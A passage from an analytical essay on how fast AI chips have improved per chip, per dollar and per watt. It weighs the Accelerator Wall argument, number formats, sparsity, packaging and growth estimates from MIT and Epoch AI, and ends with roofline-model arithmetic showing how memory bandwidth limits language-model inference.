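The hard part is estimating what transistors would have given on their own. Fuchs and Wentzlaff fitted curves to the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. Their formula for the number of transistors on a chip is

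4.99 billion × *D*^0.877,

where *D* is the chip's area in square millimetres divided by the square of its process node in nanometres. A chip of 800 square millimetres at 5 nanometres has a *D* of 800 / 25 = 32 and therefore about 104 billion transistors. A second set of curves allows for power. With unlimited electricity, that chip could do about 1,000 times the work of a 25-square-millimetre chip at 45 nanometres, but within 800 watts it could do only about 300 times as much.

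They applied the method to four kinds of work. One was running neural networks on FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after purchase.

| Work | Chips | Gain in speed | Share from design | Further gain projected at 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding | Custom chips | 64× | Below 1× for the fastest | 3–130× |
| Game graphics | GPUs | up to 16× | 1.0–1.6× | 1.4–2.5× |
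| Image recognition with neural networks | FPGAs | 9–24× | up to 6× | 2.1–3.4× |
| Bitcoin mining | Custom chips | about 600× | about 2× | 2–20× |

In three of the four cases, almost all the improvement came from transistors. In games, a 16-nanometre GPU used its transistors about as well as a 65-nanometre one. The first designs on each new process node did worse than their predecessors, then recovered as engineers got used to the node. Bitcoin miners made an enormous gain by switching from CPUs to custom chips, which are now about 600,000 times as fast as the CPU in the comparison. They could make that switch only once, and later gains depended on better manufacturing.

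Neural networks were the exception, with design contributing a gain of up to sixfold in about four years, although the fastest FPGAs were ahead because they used more of the chip, not because their designs were cleverer. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected design's contribution to level off as the field matured, but thought new algorithms might bring more gains. They did not measure GPUs or TPUs running neural networks, so their evidence on AI chips is indirect.

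They also gave a theoretical reason for the plateau. There are only so many ways to fit a given calculation to hardware. Designers can strip out circuits the task doesn't need, run many copies of a circuit side by side, or build special circuits for particular steps. In simulations of 16 programs, copying circuits produced most of the extra speed, and smaller transistors saved most of the energy. Copying circuits takes more transistors, so specialised chips still depend on transistors shrinking, the source of gains they were supposed to replace.

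This result depends partly on how Fuchs and Wentzlaff divide gains between manufacturing and design. Unlike Danowitz and colleagues, they attribute gains from additional transistors, as well as from faster ones, to manufacturing, and only the remaining gains to design. Their method suits the question of what happens when transistors stop improving, because designers would then no longer get additional ones.

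The projections in the last column are already out of date. They assume that 5 nanometres is the final process node and that a GPU draws at most 345 watts, but manufacturers have since moved to 3 nanometres and Nvidia's H100 draws 700 watts. Both assumptions made the limit look closer than it was.

### Google's reply

In 2026 Jouppi and colleagues wrote that Google's TPUs "have hurdled the Accelerator Wall". Their main evidence is the 3,600-fold growth in the speed of a whole TPU supercomputer, which by 2025 had 36 times as many chips as in 2017 and 123 times the rated power. This growth matters to a company that wants to train a large model quickly, but the Accelerator Wall is a claim about how much better each chip gets, and part of the growth came from adding chips.

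The fair comparison, between single dies using the same number format, shows a gain of about 25-fold. Google made the 2017 chip at 16 nanometres. If the 2025 chip used a 5-nanometre process, the formula above implies that it fits (16 / 5)^(2 × 0.877), or about 7.7, times as many transistors in the same area. That leaves a factor of a little over 3 for larger dies, faster clocks, more power and better design combined. A finer process would leave less. Measured by speed per watt, less of the gain comes from smaller transistors, because shrinking them has increased their density much faster than it has reduced their energy use.

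Google's engineers also describe the later chips as growing mainly "in scale and number of components", with few new features in the design. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that copying circuits in this way depends on transistors. They defined the wall as the best that accelerators can do after transistors stop improving. Transistors improved throughout the TPU's history, so no TPU has reached that wall yet.

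Even so, peak speed per TPU at 16 bits rose more than eightfold between the third generation and the fifth. This counts against a loose reading of the 2019 paper, in which specialised chips improve for two generations and then stall. Peak speed can keep growing this way as long as designers get more transistors, power or silicon.

### Which gains can happen again

Whether AI chips can keep improving depends on how much more each source of gain can contribute. The sources below are from Dally's breakdown, plus die area.

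| Source of gain | Used so far | Floor or ceiling | Can it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 32 bits down to 4 | Models lose accuracy, and arithmetic needs at least 1 bit | Two more halvings at most |
| Complex instructions | Overhead down from 20 times the energy of the arithmetic to about a tenth of the total | Overhead can't fall below zero | No, about 1.1× is left |
| Sparsity | Skipping 2 weights in every 4 | Models lose accuracy as developers remove more weights | Perhaps, in one or two steps |
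| Die area | Dies as large as the printing machines allow | The area one exposure covers | No |
| Packaging | Two compute dies and up to eight HBM stacks | Power, cooling and the price of each added piece | Yes for speed per chip, much less for speed per dollar or per watt |
| Manufacturing process | 3× speed per watt from 28 nm to 4 nm | The size and voltage of transistors | Yes, slowly |

Of these, only packaging and manufacturing can clearly repeat. Number formats have the most uncertain remainder, and they are also where Dettmers knows most.

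### How low precision can go

Developers can now convert a finished model to 4 bits with little loss of accuracy. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* compares DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, in 8-bit numbers and in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. With NVFP4, its score fell from 85 to 84 on a broad test of knowledge and from 81 to 80 on hard science questions, and rose from 89 to 91 on a mathematics competition. A model shouldn't get better at mathematics by losing precision, so differences of this size are probably noise. The figures come from Nvidia, which sells the chips, and cover only one model.

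Training is harder because the model's weights change by tiny amounts at each step, and rounding can erase those changes. NVIDIA says its method for training in 4 bits matches the accuracy of 8-bit and 16-bit training. For the version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, it says 4-bit training is 1.9 times as fast as 8-bit training. For inference, it claims 3 times the peak speed. Halving the bits usually only doubles the speed, so the threefold gain probably also reflects extra circuits for 4-bit arithmetic.

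These results show that one of Dettmers's warnings came at least one halving of bit width too early. The Decoder's *Scaling laws for precision* describes a study of the trade-offs between a model's size, training data and number format. Dettmers called the study "the most important paper in a long time" and took it to show that quantization had reached its limits. The article said that even 8-bit training was nearing its limits for the largest models. The study tested models of up to 1.7 billion weights, and Nvidia has since reported 4-bit training of a model more than 200 times that size.

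Some 4-bit formats work better than others, however. In one training run that NVIDIA describes, a model using a rival format called MXFP4 needed 36 percent more text to learn as much as one using NVFP4. A format that doubles the speed but needs 36 percent more text makes training only 2 / 1.36, or 1.47, times as fast. If a 2-bit format doubled the speed again but needed twice as much text, moving from 4 bits to 2 would gain nothing. Using fewer bits stops helping once the extra work cancels the extra speed, and that point probably lies above one bit.

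Inference has a similar balance. A memory of 140 gigabytes can hold 70 billion weights at 16 bits, 280 billion at 4 bits or 560 billion at 2 bits. More weights usually improve a model's answers and fewer bits per weight worsen them, so some number of bits is best for any fixed amount of memory. Dettmers says he has worked out which formats are optimal and that chip makers have already adopted them. He argues that designers can now only trade memory savings against speed, because a more elaborate encoding packs the weights into less memory but slows the arithmetic.

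Dally accepts the trade-off but puts the optimum well below four bits. If he is right, the number of bits can be halved at most twice more, for a gain of about fourfold.

### What the other sources have left

Complex instructions are the clearest example of a gain that shrinks as engineers use it. According to slides by NVIDIA (2023), a multiplication used 31.5 picojoules when it had its own instruction, 9 when four shared one, and 2.2 when 64 shared one. The arithmetic accounted for 1.7 of those 2.2 picojoules, so larger instructions could save at most 0.5 picojoules, less than a quarter of the energy. Designers have since achieved part of that saving.

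Sparsity could in principle yield further gains. Today's GPUs skip at most half the weights. A chip that skipped three in every four could be twice as fast as they are, and one that skipped nine in ten could be five times as fast. But each further cut removes weights that affect the answer more.

The GPU data that Fuchs and Wentzlaff collected by July 2018 already included a die of 815 square millimetres, about as large as today's biggest. The limit on die size fits Dettmers's date better than the features he lists do. Until dies reached that limit, a company could make a faster GPU by making a larger die. Since then, it has had to put several dies in a package to add area.

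Dettmers counts HBM as a one-off feature, but it has improved repeatedly. Google's chips went from two stacks of HBM in 2017 to eight in 2025, and each stack became about 2.6 times as fast, for a total gain of about tenfold. Only the 2.6-fold gain per stack resembles the old kind of progress, in which the same part got better, because the six added stacks must also be bought and powered. In an old forum comment, tim_dettmers, then a PhD student, wrote that 3D memory was so hard to produce reliably that it was "almost not economically viable". If he meant stacked memory such as HBM, he was too pessimistic, since most AI accelerators now use it.

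Manufacturing still improves at a modest rate. These improvements tripled speed per watt between 2012 and 2024, a gain of about 10 percent a year. Some parts of a chip benefit less than others. Jouppi and colleagues report that the density of on-chip memory grew more slowly than that of arithmetic circuits, so the fast memory on a TPU only quadrupled in eight years although the die became much larger.

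### Whether new kinds of gain will appear

The table covers only sources that engineers have already found. A list made for GPUs in 2012 would have left out matrix instructions and per-group scale factors, and a list made today could also miss some sources.

Koch and Patel (2025) describe some candidates in *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory*, their report on a 2024 conference of chip manufacturers. These include a 2-nanometre process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, new ways to join chips, memory stacked in three dimensions, transistors stacked on top of one another, and materials a few atoms thick. Most of these candidates would extend manufacturing and packaging, the two sources of gains that can already recur. Koch and Patel warn that some ideas at such conferences will probably never reach the market.

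Processing in memory, which means doing some of the calculation inside the memory, would be a newer kind of gain. In slides for a January 2026 panel, published by Stanford (2026), Ralph Wittig of AMD argues that HBM in its current layout is reaching its limits, and that as much as 90 percent of its power can go into moving data, mostly sideways across the chips. Processing in memory would save part of that energy, but this gain would also be limited, because the energy used to move data can't fall below zero.

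*Area bloating and the future of specialization* (2026), from Princeton, where Fuchs and Wentzlaff also wrote their paper, models accelerators over the next eight process nodes. It notes that specialised chips flourished in the past decade because transistors kept shrinking while their voltage stopped falling, which gave designers plenty of transistors and a strong reason to save energy. The shrinking is now slowing too.

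A series of one-off gains can compound for as long as new ones arrive. Microprocessors used up several, and Dennard scaling kept improving them in between. AI chips instead get about 10 percent a year from manufacturing. For speed per watt to grow at the Moore's law pace of 41 percent a year, other sources have to add about 28 percent a year, or a doubling roughly every three years. If they supply only one doubling in a decade, chips will be about 5 times as efficient after ten years instead of 32 times.

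Dettmers expects few new doublings because he thinks the remaining ideas are refinements of old ones. Dally expects several, but since sparsity he has added only one new kind of gain to his breakdown, the second die.

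## How fast AI chips have improved per chip, per dollar and per watt

Researchers outside the chip companies have measured progress using published specifications, prices and sales estimates. Their results offer a test of Dally's 5,000-fold gain and of Dettmers's claim that performance per cost peaked around 2018. Their growth rates for arithmetic speed range from 28 to 73 percent a year, mostly because they measured different things.

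### Nvidia's datacenter GPUs since 2007

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT collected specifications for 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. They took each GPU's peak speed, using its tensor cores if it had any, and fitted an exponential curve to each measure. They then did the same for 18 GPUs, the fastest of each year for which they could find a price.

| Measure | All datacenter GPUs | Fastest GPU of each year |
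|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62% a year (doubles in 1.4 years) | 69% (1.3 years) |
| FP32 speed | 51% (1.7 years) | 58% (1.5 years) |
| FP64 speed | 20–40% (3.8–2.1 years) | 41% (2 years) |
| FP16 speed per dollar | 41% (2 years) | 38% (2.2 years) |
| FP32 speed per dollar | 31% (2.5 years) | 29% (2.8 years) |
| FP16 speed per watt | 55% (1.6 years) | 55% (1.6 years) |
| Launch price | 15% (5 years) | 23% (3.4 years) |
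| Rated power | 5% (15 years) | 9% (8.5 years) |

A few of these rates come from dividing one growth factor by another. For example, the fastest GPUs' FP16 speed grew 1.687-fold a year and their price 1.227-fold, so their speed per dollar grew about 1.38-fold a year (1.687 / 1.227).

The fastest GPUs gained speed more quickly than the line as a whole, but their performance per dollar improved slightly more slowly because their prices also rose faster. The per-dollar rates are the least certain in the table. Nvidia rarely publishes list prices for datacenter GPUs, which large customers buy in negotiated bulk deals, and the researchers found prices for only 68 of the 102. Their price curve explains about half of the variation in launch prices, while their FP16 curve explains 91 percent of the variation in speed.

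Nvidia builds some GPUs with many units for FP64, the 64-bit format that scientists use for simulations, and others with few. FP64 speed grew 40 percent a year in GPUs with many of these units and 20 percent a year in those with few. The B300, Nvidia's top GPU of 2025, has few, and AMD's best GPU of that year is about 63 times as fast at FP64. Nvidia has been using silicon that once did 64-bit arithmetic for the short formats that AI uses. This raises FP16 speed, but it is a one-off gain because the B300 has few FP64 units left to replace.

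The FP16 rate includes another one-off gain. Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 circuits before 2016, so the researchers used FP32 speeds for earlier chips, and the series includes one switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The FP32 rate of 51 percent avoids this, but it includes the tensor cores' switch to 32-bit work in 2020, when Nvidia introduced TF32, a format with FP32's range but a shorter fraction.

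A study of one company's chips could reflect that company's choices instead of the state of the technology, but rivals' chips reached about the same speed. Nvidia's best GPU was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's in FP16 in 2017, but by 2025 AMD's best was 12 percent faster than Nvidia's, though it was rated for 27 percent more power.

### A slower estimate

In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman (2024) estimates that FP16 speed has grown only 36 percent a year. Rahman works at Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a database of AI chips.

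Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. First, Epoch AI's data covered about 170 chips from many makers, so a seldom-used chip counts as much as an Nvidia flagship. Second, Epoch AI tracks ordinary arithmetic units and tensor cores separately, while Del Sozzo and colleagues pool them because designers can trade one for the other on the same silicon.

The pooled rate better describes past gains for AI developers, who run nearly all their arithmetic on tensor cores. But tensor cores could be introduced only once, and Rahman counts their effect on top of the 36 percent, so his lower rate may be the better guide to what can continue.

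The estimates nearly agree on speed per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP32 speed per dollar grew 31 percent a year, compared with 30 percent in Epoch AI's data. An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs sold between 2006 and 2021, including many for gaming, found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 33 percent a year. The best GPUs of each month improved more slowly, doubling their speed per dollar every 2.95 years.

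### Energy efficiency

Rahman (2024) estimates in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the FP16 speed per watt of leading GPUs and TPUs doubles every two years. The MIT rate is higher, at 55 percent a year. Google's TPUs have improved by 40 percent a year at a constant number format and by 53 percent with the move to FP8.

Recent GPUs have improved more slowly than these averages. Rahman puts Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, at 1.4 trillion FP16 operations per second per watt. The B300 does 2,250 trillion per second at 1,100 watts, or about 2 trillion per watt, a gain of 46 percent in three years, or about 13 percent a year. Measured in bit-operations, which account for the B300's faster 4-bit arithmetic, efficiency rose 2.3-fold, or about 31 percent a year.

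Three years is a short period, and a later generation could catch up, as Google's Ironwood did after TPU v5p. But the 13 percent is close to the 10 percent a year that manufacturing alone contributed between 2012 and 2024, according to Dally's figures, so new design ideas seem to have added little when the number format stays the same.

### What mixing number formats does

At a trade show in 2024, Nvidia presented a thousandfold gain in AI computing over eight years. It compared the P100 of 2016, which did 19 TFLOP/s in FP16, with a Blackwell GPU that did 20,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this implies growth of 138 percent a year, about twice the highest rate in their own estimates. They object that this trend, known as Huang's law, is based on the peak speeds of only five GPU generations, each measured in the shortest number format it supports.

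Undoing the changes one at a time shows how much each contributes:

| What the comparison includes | Gain, 2016–2024 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 to FP4, sparsity, two dies | 1,050× | about 140% |
| FP16 to FP4, two dies | 530× | 119% |
| Same format, two dies | 132× | 84% |
| Same format, one die | 66× | 69% |

Even the last row includes the gain from adding tensor cores, which the P100 lacked. The V100 had them and reached 125 TFLOP/s in 2017. Measured from the V100, the gain is 20-fold in seven years, or 53 percent a year, and 39 percent a year per die.

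Nvidia's comparison reflects a real gain, because a developer who runs a model in 4 bits where others once used 16 does get the extra speed. But Del Sozzo and colleagues call the mixing of formats "questionable" as history and "certainly incorrect" as a basis for prediction, because the number of bits can't keep falling. The criticism about prediction is the stronger one, and it also applies to Dally's 5,000-fold figure, which includes a factor of 32 from number formats.

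The choice of format matters even more for the newest GPUs. Nvidia's 2024 B200 does 9,000 TFLOP/s in FP4, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. That implies 2,250 in FP16, by the usual rule that speed doubles each time the number of bits halves. The B300, a year later, also does 2,250 in FP16, but 14,000 in FP4. Nvidia's flagship therefore gained nothing over that year if measured in FP16, but 56 percent if measured in bit-operations per second.

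### What each dollar of spending bought

In the MIT curves every GPU model counts equally, whether Nvidia sold thousands or millions. Epoch AI weights chips by sales instead, using 24 models for which it could estimate both price and units sold. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it calculates

performance per dollar = Σ (bit-operations per second of chip *i* × units sold of chip *i*) / Σ (price of chip *i* × units sold of chip *i*).

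This is the same as averaging the chips' performance per dollar, weighted by how much buyers spent on each. On a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price counts as 1, buyers in early 2023 spent $0.76 billion on A100s at 0.63, $1.83 billion on H100s and H200s at 0.80, and $1.19 billion on other chips averaging 1.28. The average is (0.76 × 0.63 + 1.83 × 0.80 + 1.19 × 1.28) / 3.78, or 0.92. Repeating the sum for later quarters gives:

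| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | – |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | – |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q3 2025 | 2.27 | 72% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while most buyers were still choosing Nvidia's H100, and then approached a doubling every year as they switched to Blackwell.

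The series has one large step, so the trend depends on the start and end dates. The average rose 2.5-fold over the two and three-quarter years from the first quarter to the last, or 40 percent a year. By the final quarter, when Blackwell accounted for most of the spending, the average was rising by only about 2 percent a quarter. Epoch AI calculated its interval by resampling the twelve quarters, which can't show how a second or third step would change the trend, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

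Epoch AI also lists limits of its method. It relies on peak speeds, counts chips when they are sold rather than when they start working, and uses a single price throughout for most chips, although customers pay different amounts.

Epoch AI also defines price differently for different companies. For Nvidia's chips, it uses what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit margin. Google and Amazon make chips mainly for their own datacenters, so it uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. By this method Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 at the end of 2025, against 2.3 for Nvidia's GB300, a version of the same GPU as the B300. Some of that lead comes from the different definitions of price. If a GPU cost $10,000 to make and sold for $40,000, using the manufacturing cost as its price would quadruple its performance per dollar without any change to the chip.

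A shift of spending from Nvidia to in-house chips would therefore raise the average even if no chip improved. The effect looks small so far, since leaving out the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2, the two in-house chips that Epoch AI lists separately, lowers the average for the last quarter of 2025 only from 2.32 to 2.18.

### Did performance per cost peak in 2018?

The V100 was Nvidia's fastest datacenter GPU in both 2017 and 2018, so it is the right chip for testing Dettmers's claim. Epoch AI doesn't give a price for the V100, but it puts the GB300 at 5.5 times the launch price of the older P100 in constant dollars. The V100's price can therefore be compared with the P100's, and it was probably higher, since launch prices of the fastest GPUs rose 23 percent a year.

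In FP16 the Blackwell Ultra GPU, sold as the B300 or GB300, is 2,250 / 125 = 18 times as fast as the V100. In bit-operations per second, the V100 does 125 × 16 = 2,000 trillion and the newer GPU 14,000 × 4 = 56,000 trillion, which is 28 times as many. Dividing by the ratio of prices gives the gain per dollar:

| Assumed V100 price | Gain per dollar, FP16 | Gain per dollar, bit-operations |
|---|---|---|
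| Same as the P100 | 3.3× (16% a year) | 5.1× (23% a year) |
| 1.5 times the P100 | 4.9× (22% a year) | 7.6× (29% a year) |
| Twice the P100 | 6.5× (26% a year) | 10× (34% a year) |

Performance per dollar could have peaked with the V100 only if Nvidia had sold it for less than a third of the price of the slower P100, or less than a fifth if performance is measured in bit-operations. The claim of a peak is therefore wrong, at least for datacenter GPUs at peak speed.

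Dettmers is right, however, that progress slowed. The V100 was 6.6 times as fast in FP16 as the P100 of a year earlier, so even at twice the price it would have offered 3.3 times the speed per dollar. No later generation has come close to that gain in a year. The gain from the A100 of 2020 to the H100 of 2022 was especially small. In early 2023, a dollar spent on H100s bought only 27 percent more bit-operations per second than a dollar spent on A100s. But two years later, a GB300 offered 2.3 times as many per dollar as an H100.

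### Chips shipped in 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still puts growth in performance per dollar at 49 percent a year, but its data end in 2025 and don't yet include Nvidia's Vera Rubin. The available data on the newest chips are modelled speeds, the makers' own tests and shipment totals.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index that estimates a chip's inference capacity from its memory and links to other chips as well as its arithmetic. The index models a chatbot or agent that has already stored 262,000 tokens of conversation and reads about 1,000 new ones with each request, according to a Russian-language news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). On this index, the GB300 has 8 times the capacity of the H200, the last version of the H100's design, and Vera Rubin has about 2.2 times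 that of the GB300.

These numbers are hard to compare with peak speeds. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the H200 with the B300 because the United States decides which chips need an export licence partly by their bit-operations per second, and it now lets approved foreign customers buy the H200. Put together, the two sources give four answers for roughly the same step between chips:

| H200 to Blackwell Ultra | Gain |
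|---|---|
| Peak speed in FP8 | 2.3× |
| Bit-operations per second | 3.5× |
| Bit-operations per second per dollar | 2.6× |
| Modelled inference capacity | 8× |

The 8-fold gain is the most relevant to an operator serving long conversations, but it is also the least certain. When Epoch AI tested the index's predictions with Kimi K3, a large model with freely available weights, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. The index doesn't account for how mature the software is or how well a particular model suits the chip. It also shows a much smaller gain for the later step to Vera Rubin than for the step to Blackwell Ultra.

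AMD says its new GPU, the MI455X, produced 21,333 tokens a second running DeepSeek-R1 on MLPerf, the industry's standard speed test for AI systems, up to 30 percent more than Nvidia's published result for Vera Rubin. PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* points out that AMD compared its own laboratory measurement from October with a result Nvidia had submitted earlier, so nobody has tested the two chips side by side. The test also supplies all requests at once, which favours total throughput over quick replies. Still, the result suggests that AMD's best GPU is again close to Nvidia's.

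Shipment totals for 2026 reflect both better chips and more chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, 65 percent more than in the second, while the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled. The average chip was therefore about 20 percent more powerful than three months before, because newer models made up more of the total. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* also reports a total. The 4.6-fold rise, up to mid-2026, is for all the AI chips sold so far, and their peak 8-bit computing power rose 2.6-fold over the same year. Both figures are far above any measured rate of improvement per chip or per dollar because companies bought many more chips.

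### AI chips and microprocessors side by side

| Chips and measure | Period | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed per chip** | | | |
| Fastest microprocessors, test programs | 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| Fastest microprocessors, test programs | 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Nvidia datacenter GPUs, FP32 peak | 2007–2025 | 51% | 1.7 years |
| Nvidia datacenter GPUs, FP16 peak | 2007–2025 | 62% | 1.4 years |
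| **Speed per dollar** | | | |
| Microprocessors | 1994–2004 | 48% | 1.8 years |
| Microprocessors | 2008–2013 | 8% | 9 years |
| Nvidia datacenter GPUs, FP32 peak | 2007–2025 | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Nvidia datacenter GPUs, FP16 peak | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2 years |
| AI chips sold, bit-operations | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| **Speed per watt** | | | |
| Fastest microprocessors (rough estimate) | 1986–2003 | about 19% | 4 years |
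| Leading GPUs and TPUs, FP16 peak | to 2024 | 40% | 2 years |
| Nvidia datacenter GPUs, FP16 peak | 2007–2025 | 55% | 1.6 years |

Speed per chip is the most natural comparison but the least like for like. The microprocessor rates come from running real programs, so they include time spent waiting for memory, while the GPU rates are based on peak speeds. Nvidia also calculates its peaks at a boost clock speed that a GPU can hold only briefly before it gets too hot. If GPUs have been reaching a smaller share of their peak speed over time, their real progress has been slower than the rates in the table.

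Del Sozzo and colleagues say the fastest GPUs improved 69 percent a year in FP16, only a little below the rate for Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, which an earlier researcher measured by a similar method. The GPU rate covers 18 years, whereas Intel's covers a few exceptional ones. But part of the FP16 growth came from the move to a shorter number format and the arrival of tensor cores. Measured in FP32 throughout, the fastest GPUs improved 58 percent a year.

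The per-dollar rows are easier to compare because both divide speed by purchase price, although peak speeds still overstate the GPUs' performance. In current dollars, which the MIT rates use, Epoch AI's 49 percent becomes 45 percent, slightly above the 41 percent for Nvidia's GPUs since 2007. But nearly all of the growth Epoch AI measured over the past few years came from one change of generation.

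AI chips have a better record than microprocessors on speed per watt. The fastest microprocessors became about 1,200 times as fast between 1986 and 2003, but their power rose from around 2 watts to 130, so speed per watt rose only about 18-fold. This estimate mixes figures from slightly different chips and years, but even a large error wouldn't change the ranking. Del Sozzo and colleagues write that GPU gains, unlike those of microprocessors at their peak, have come with higher power use and higher prices. The contrast in power use is doubtful, since the power of Nvidia's fastest GPUs rose about sixfold in 18 years, from 171 watts to 1,100, while that of microprocessors rose 65-fold.

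Between 1994 and 2004, microprocessor performance per dollar improved almost as fast as performance per chip. Among datacenter GPUs, by contrast, FP16 speed doubled every 1.4 years, but FP16 speed per dollar doubled every two years because GPU prices also rose.

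## Whether memory and networks let language models use faster arithmetic

When a chip runs a language model, data often reaches its arithmetic circuits too slowly for them to run at peak speed. The benefit of faster arithmetic depends on how many operations the model does with each byte it fetches and on how long linked chips wait for one another.

### The roofline model

Computer architects estimate the effect of memory with the roofline model:

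achieved speed = the lower of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte).

Memory bandwidth limits the speed of a program that does little arithmetic on each byte it reads. To reach a chip's peak speed, a program must do at least as many operations per byte as the peak speed divided by the bandwidth. For Nvidia's P100 of 2016, with a peak of 19 TFLOP/s in FP16 and a bandwidth of 732 gigabytes a second, that was 26 operations per byte. For the B200, with 2,250 TFLOP/s and 8 terabytes a second, it is 281, almost eleven times as many.

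When a model with 70 billion weights writes an answer for a single user, it does one multiplication and one addition with each two-byte weight, or one operation per byte. The B200 can read 8,000 gigabytes a second from memory, so it runs at 8 TFLOP/s, less than half a percent of its peak. It must read all 140 gigabytes of weights for each token, so it can write at most 8,000 / 140, or about 57, tokens a second. The newsletter essay *We wouldn't build a GPU today* gives the same figure.

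During prefill, the model uses each weight for every token of the prompt. A 1,000-token prompt therefore gives 1,000 operations per byte read from memory, far above the point where arithmetic, rather than memory, limits speed. Faster arithmetic directly speeds up prefill and training, so memory is mostly a bottleneck during decode, when the model writes its answer.

### Serving many users at once

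Operators serve many users at once, so that each reading of the weights advances every conversation by one token. With *N* users, operations per byte rise from 1 to *N*. If the chip had to read only the weights, 281 users would bring it to its peak arithmetic speed, and each would still get 57 tokens a second.

But each user needs a separate key-value cache, which for Llama 3 70B takes up 1.3 gigabytes after about 4,000 tokens. The weights fill 140 of the B200's 192 gigabytes of memory, leaving room for only 40 such caches. To write one token for each user, the chip reads the weights and all 40 caches, which takes 24 milliseconds. It therefore writes about 42 tokens a second for each user and about 1,670 in total, which uses a tenth of its peak arithmetic.

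More memory would raise this share, but only to 38 percent of the chip's peak, even with unlimited room for caches. Each extra user adds 140 billion operations and 1.3 billion bytes of reading, or 108 operations per byte, and the chip needs 281 to reach its peak. These figures leave out the arithmetic for comparing tokens with one another, which adds less than a tenth at this length. After 128,000 tokens, a user's cache takes up 43 gigabytes, so only one fits beside the weights. At that length, more than 90 percent of the arithmetic capacity would sit idle even with unlimited memory.

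| Work on one B200, 70-billion-weight model in FP16 | Operations per byte | Highest speed | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an answer for one user | 1 | 8 TFLOP/s | 0.4% |
| Writing for 40 users, 4,000 tokens each | 29 | 233 TFLOP/s | 10% |
| The same, with unlimited room for caches | 108 | 860 TFLOP/s | 38% |
| Reading a 1,000-token prompt | 1,000 | 2,250 TFLOP/s | 100% |

Storing the weights in 4 bits shrinks them to 35 gigabytes and leaves room for about 120 users. The chip then generates about 5,000 tokens a second, three times as many as before. This needs only about 700 TFLOP/s, less than a third of what the chip's FP16 circuits can supply. So in decode, a shorter number format helps by freeing memory, and the faster FP4 arithmetic listed on the data sheet doesn't increase speed.

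Mixture-of-experts models strain memory more because each token uses only some of the weights. With many users, the chip still has to read nearly all the weights, since different tokens use different ones. Mixtral 8×7B uses little more than a quarter of its weights for each token, so it needs 3.6 times as many users as a model of the same size that uses them all before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed. Ma and Patterson list other trends that strain memory, including longer conversations and reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate text before they answer. Only one trend on their list mainly demands more arithmetic: diffusion, a method that drafts all the tokens at once and then refines them.

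SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief*, which uses benchmarks of AMD and Nvidia chips running DeepSeek V3, explains that putting more users on each GPU lowers the cost per token but makes each user wait longer. According to the article, DeepSeek puts very many users on each GPU because it wants to keep as many of its chips as possible for research. A rival that sells fast replies can't do the same, so part of its arithmetic capacity will sit idle however good its software is.

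### The measured gap

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured how quickly arithmetic speed and memory have improved in Nvidia's datacenter GPUs since 2007. FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size doubled every 3.29 years and bandwidth every 3.41. Over ten years, arithmetic speed grew about 130 times but memory size and bandwidth only about 8 times, so the number of operations a chip can do per byte it reads rose roughly sixteenfold. For the fastest GPU of each year, bandwidth doubled every 2.68 years, but arithmetic speed also grew faster, so operations per byte still rose 14-fold per decade.

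These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap for language models, because the FP16 series includes the switch from four-byte to two-byte numbers, which also halved the bytes that memory had to deliver per number. With FP32 used throughout, the ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth grew about eightfold per decade. Ma and Patterson's figures give a smaller increase of a little under fivefold for 2012 to 2022, when Nvidia's 64-bit speed rose 80-fold and its bandwidth 17-fold, though language models don't use 64-bit numbers.

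Memory bandwidth looks even worse per dollar, growing only 7.8 percent a year in the MIT data while FP16 speed per dollar grew 41 percent. The per-dollar trend is uncertain, but if it is right, an operator whose GPUs spend their time reading memory has seen about the same yearly improvement as microprocessor buyers did after 2008.

A test of real output supports this. A study of inference economics, summarised in *We wouldn't build a GPU today*, found that tokens per second at a fixed cost improved only about 25 percent with each generation from the V100 to the A100 to the H100. That is 56 percent from 2017 to 2022, or 9 percent a year, while peak FP16 speed per chip rose nearly eightfold. The study attributes most of the shortfall to delays in the links between chips, and finds that memory bandwidth matters more when conversations are long. The essay reports these results second-hand, and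 they do not cover Blackwell, Nvidia's largest recent step.

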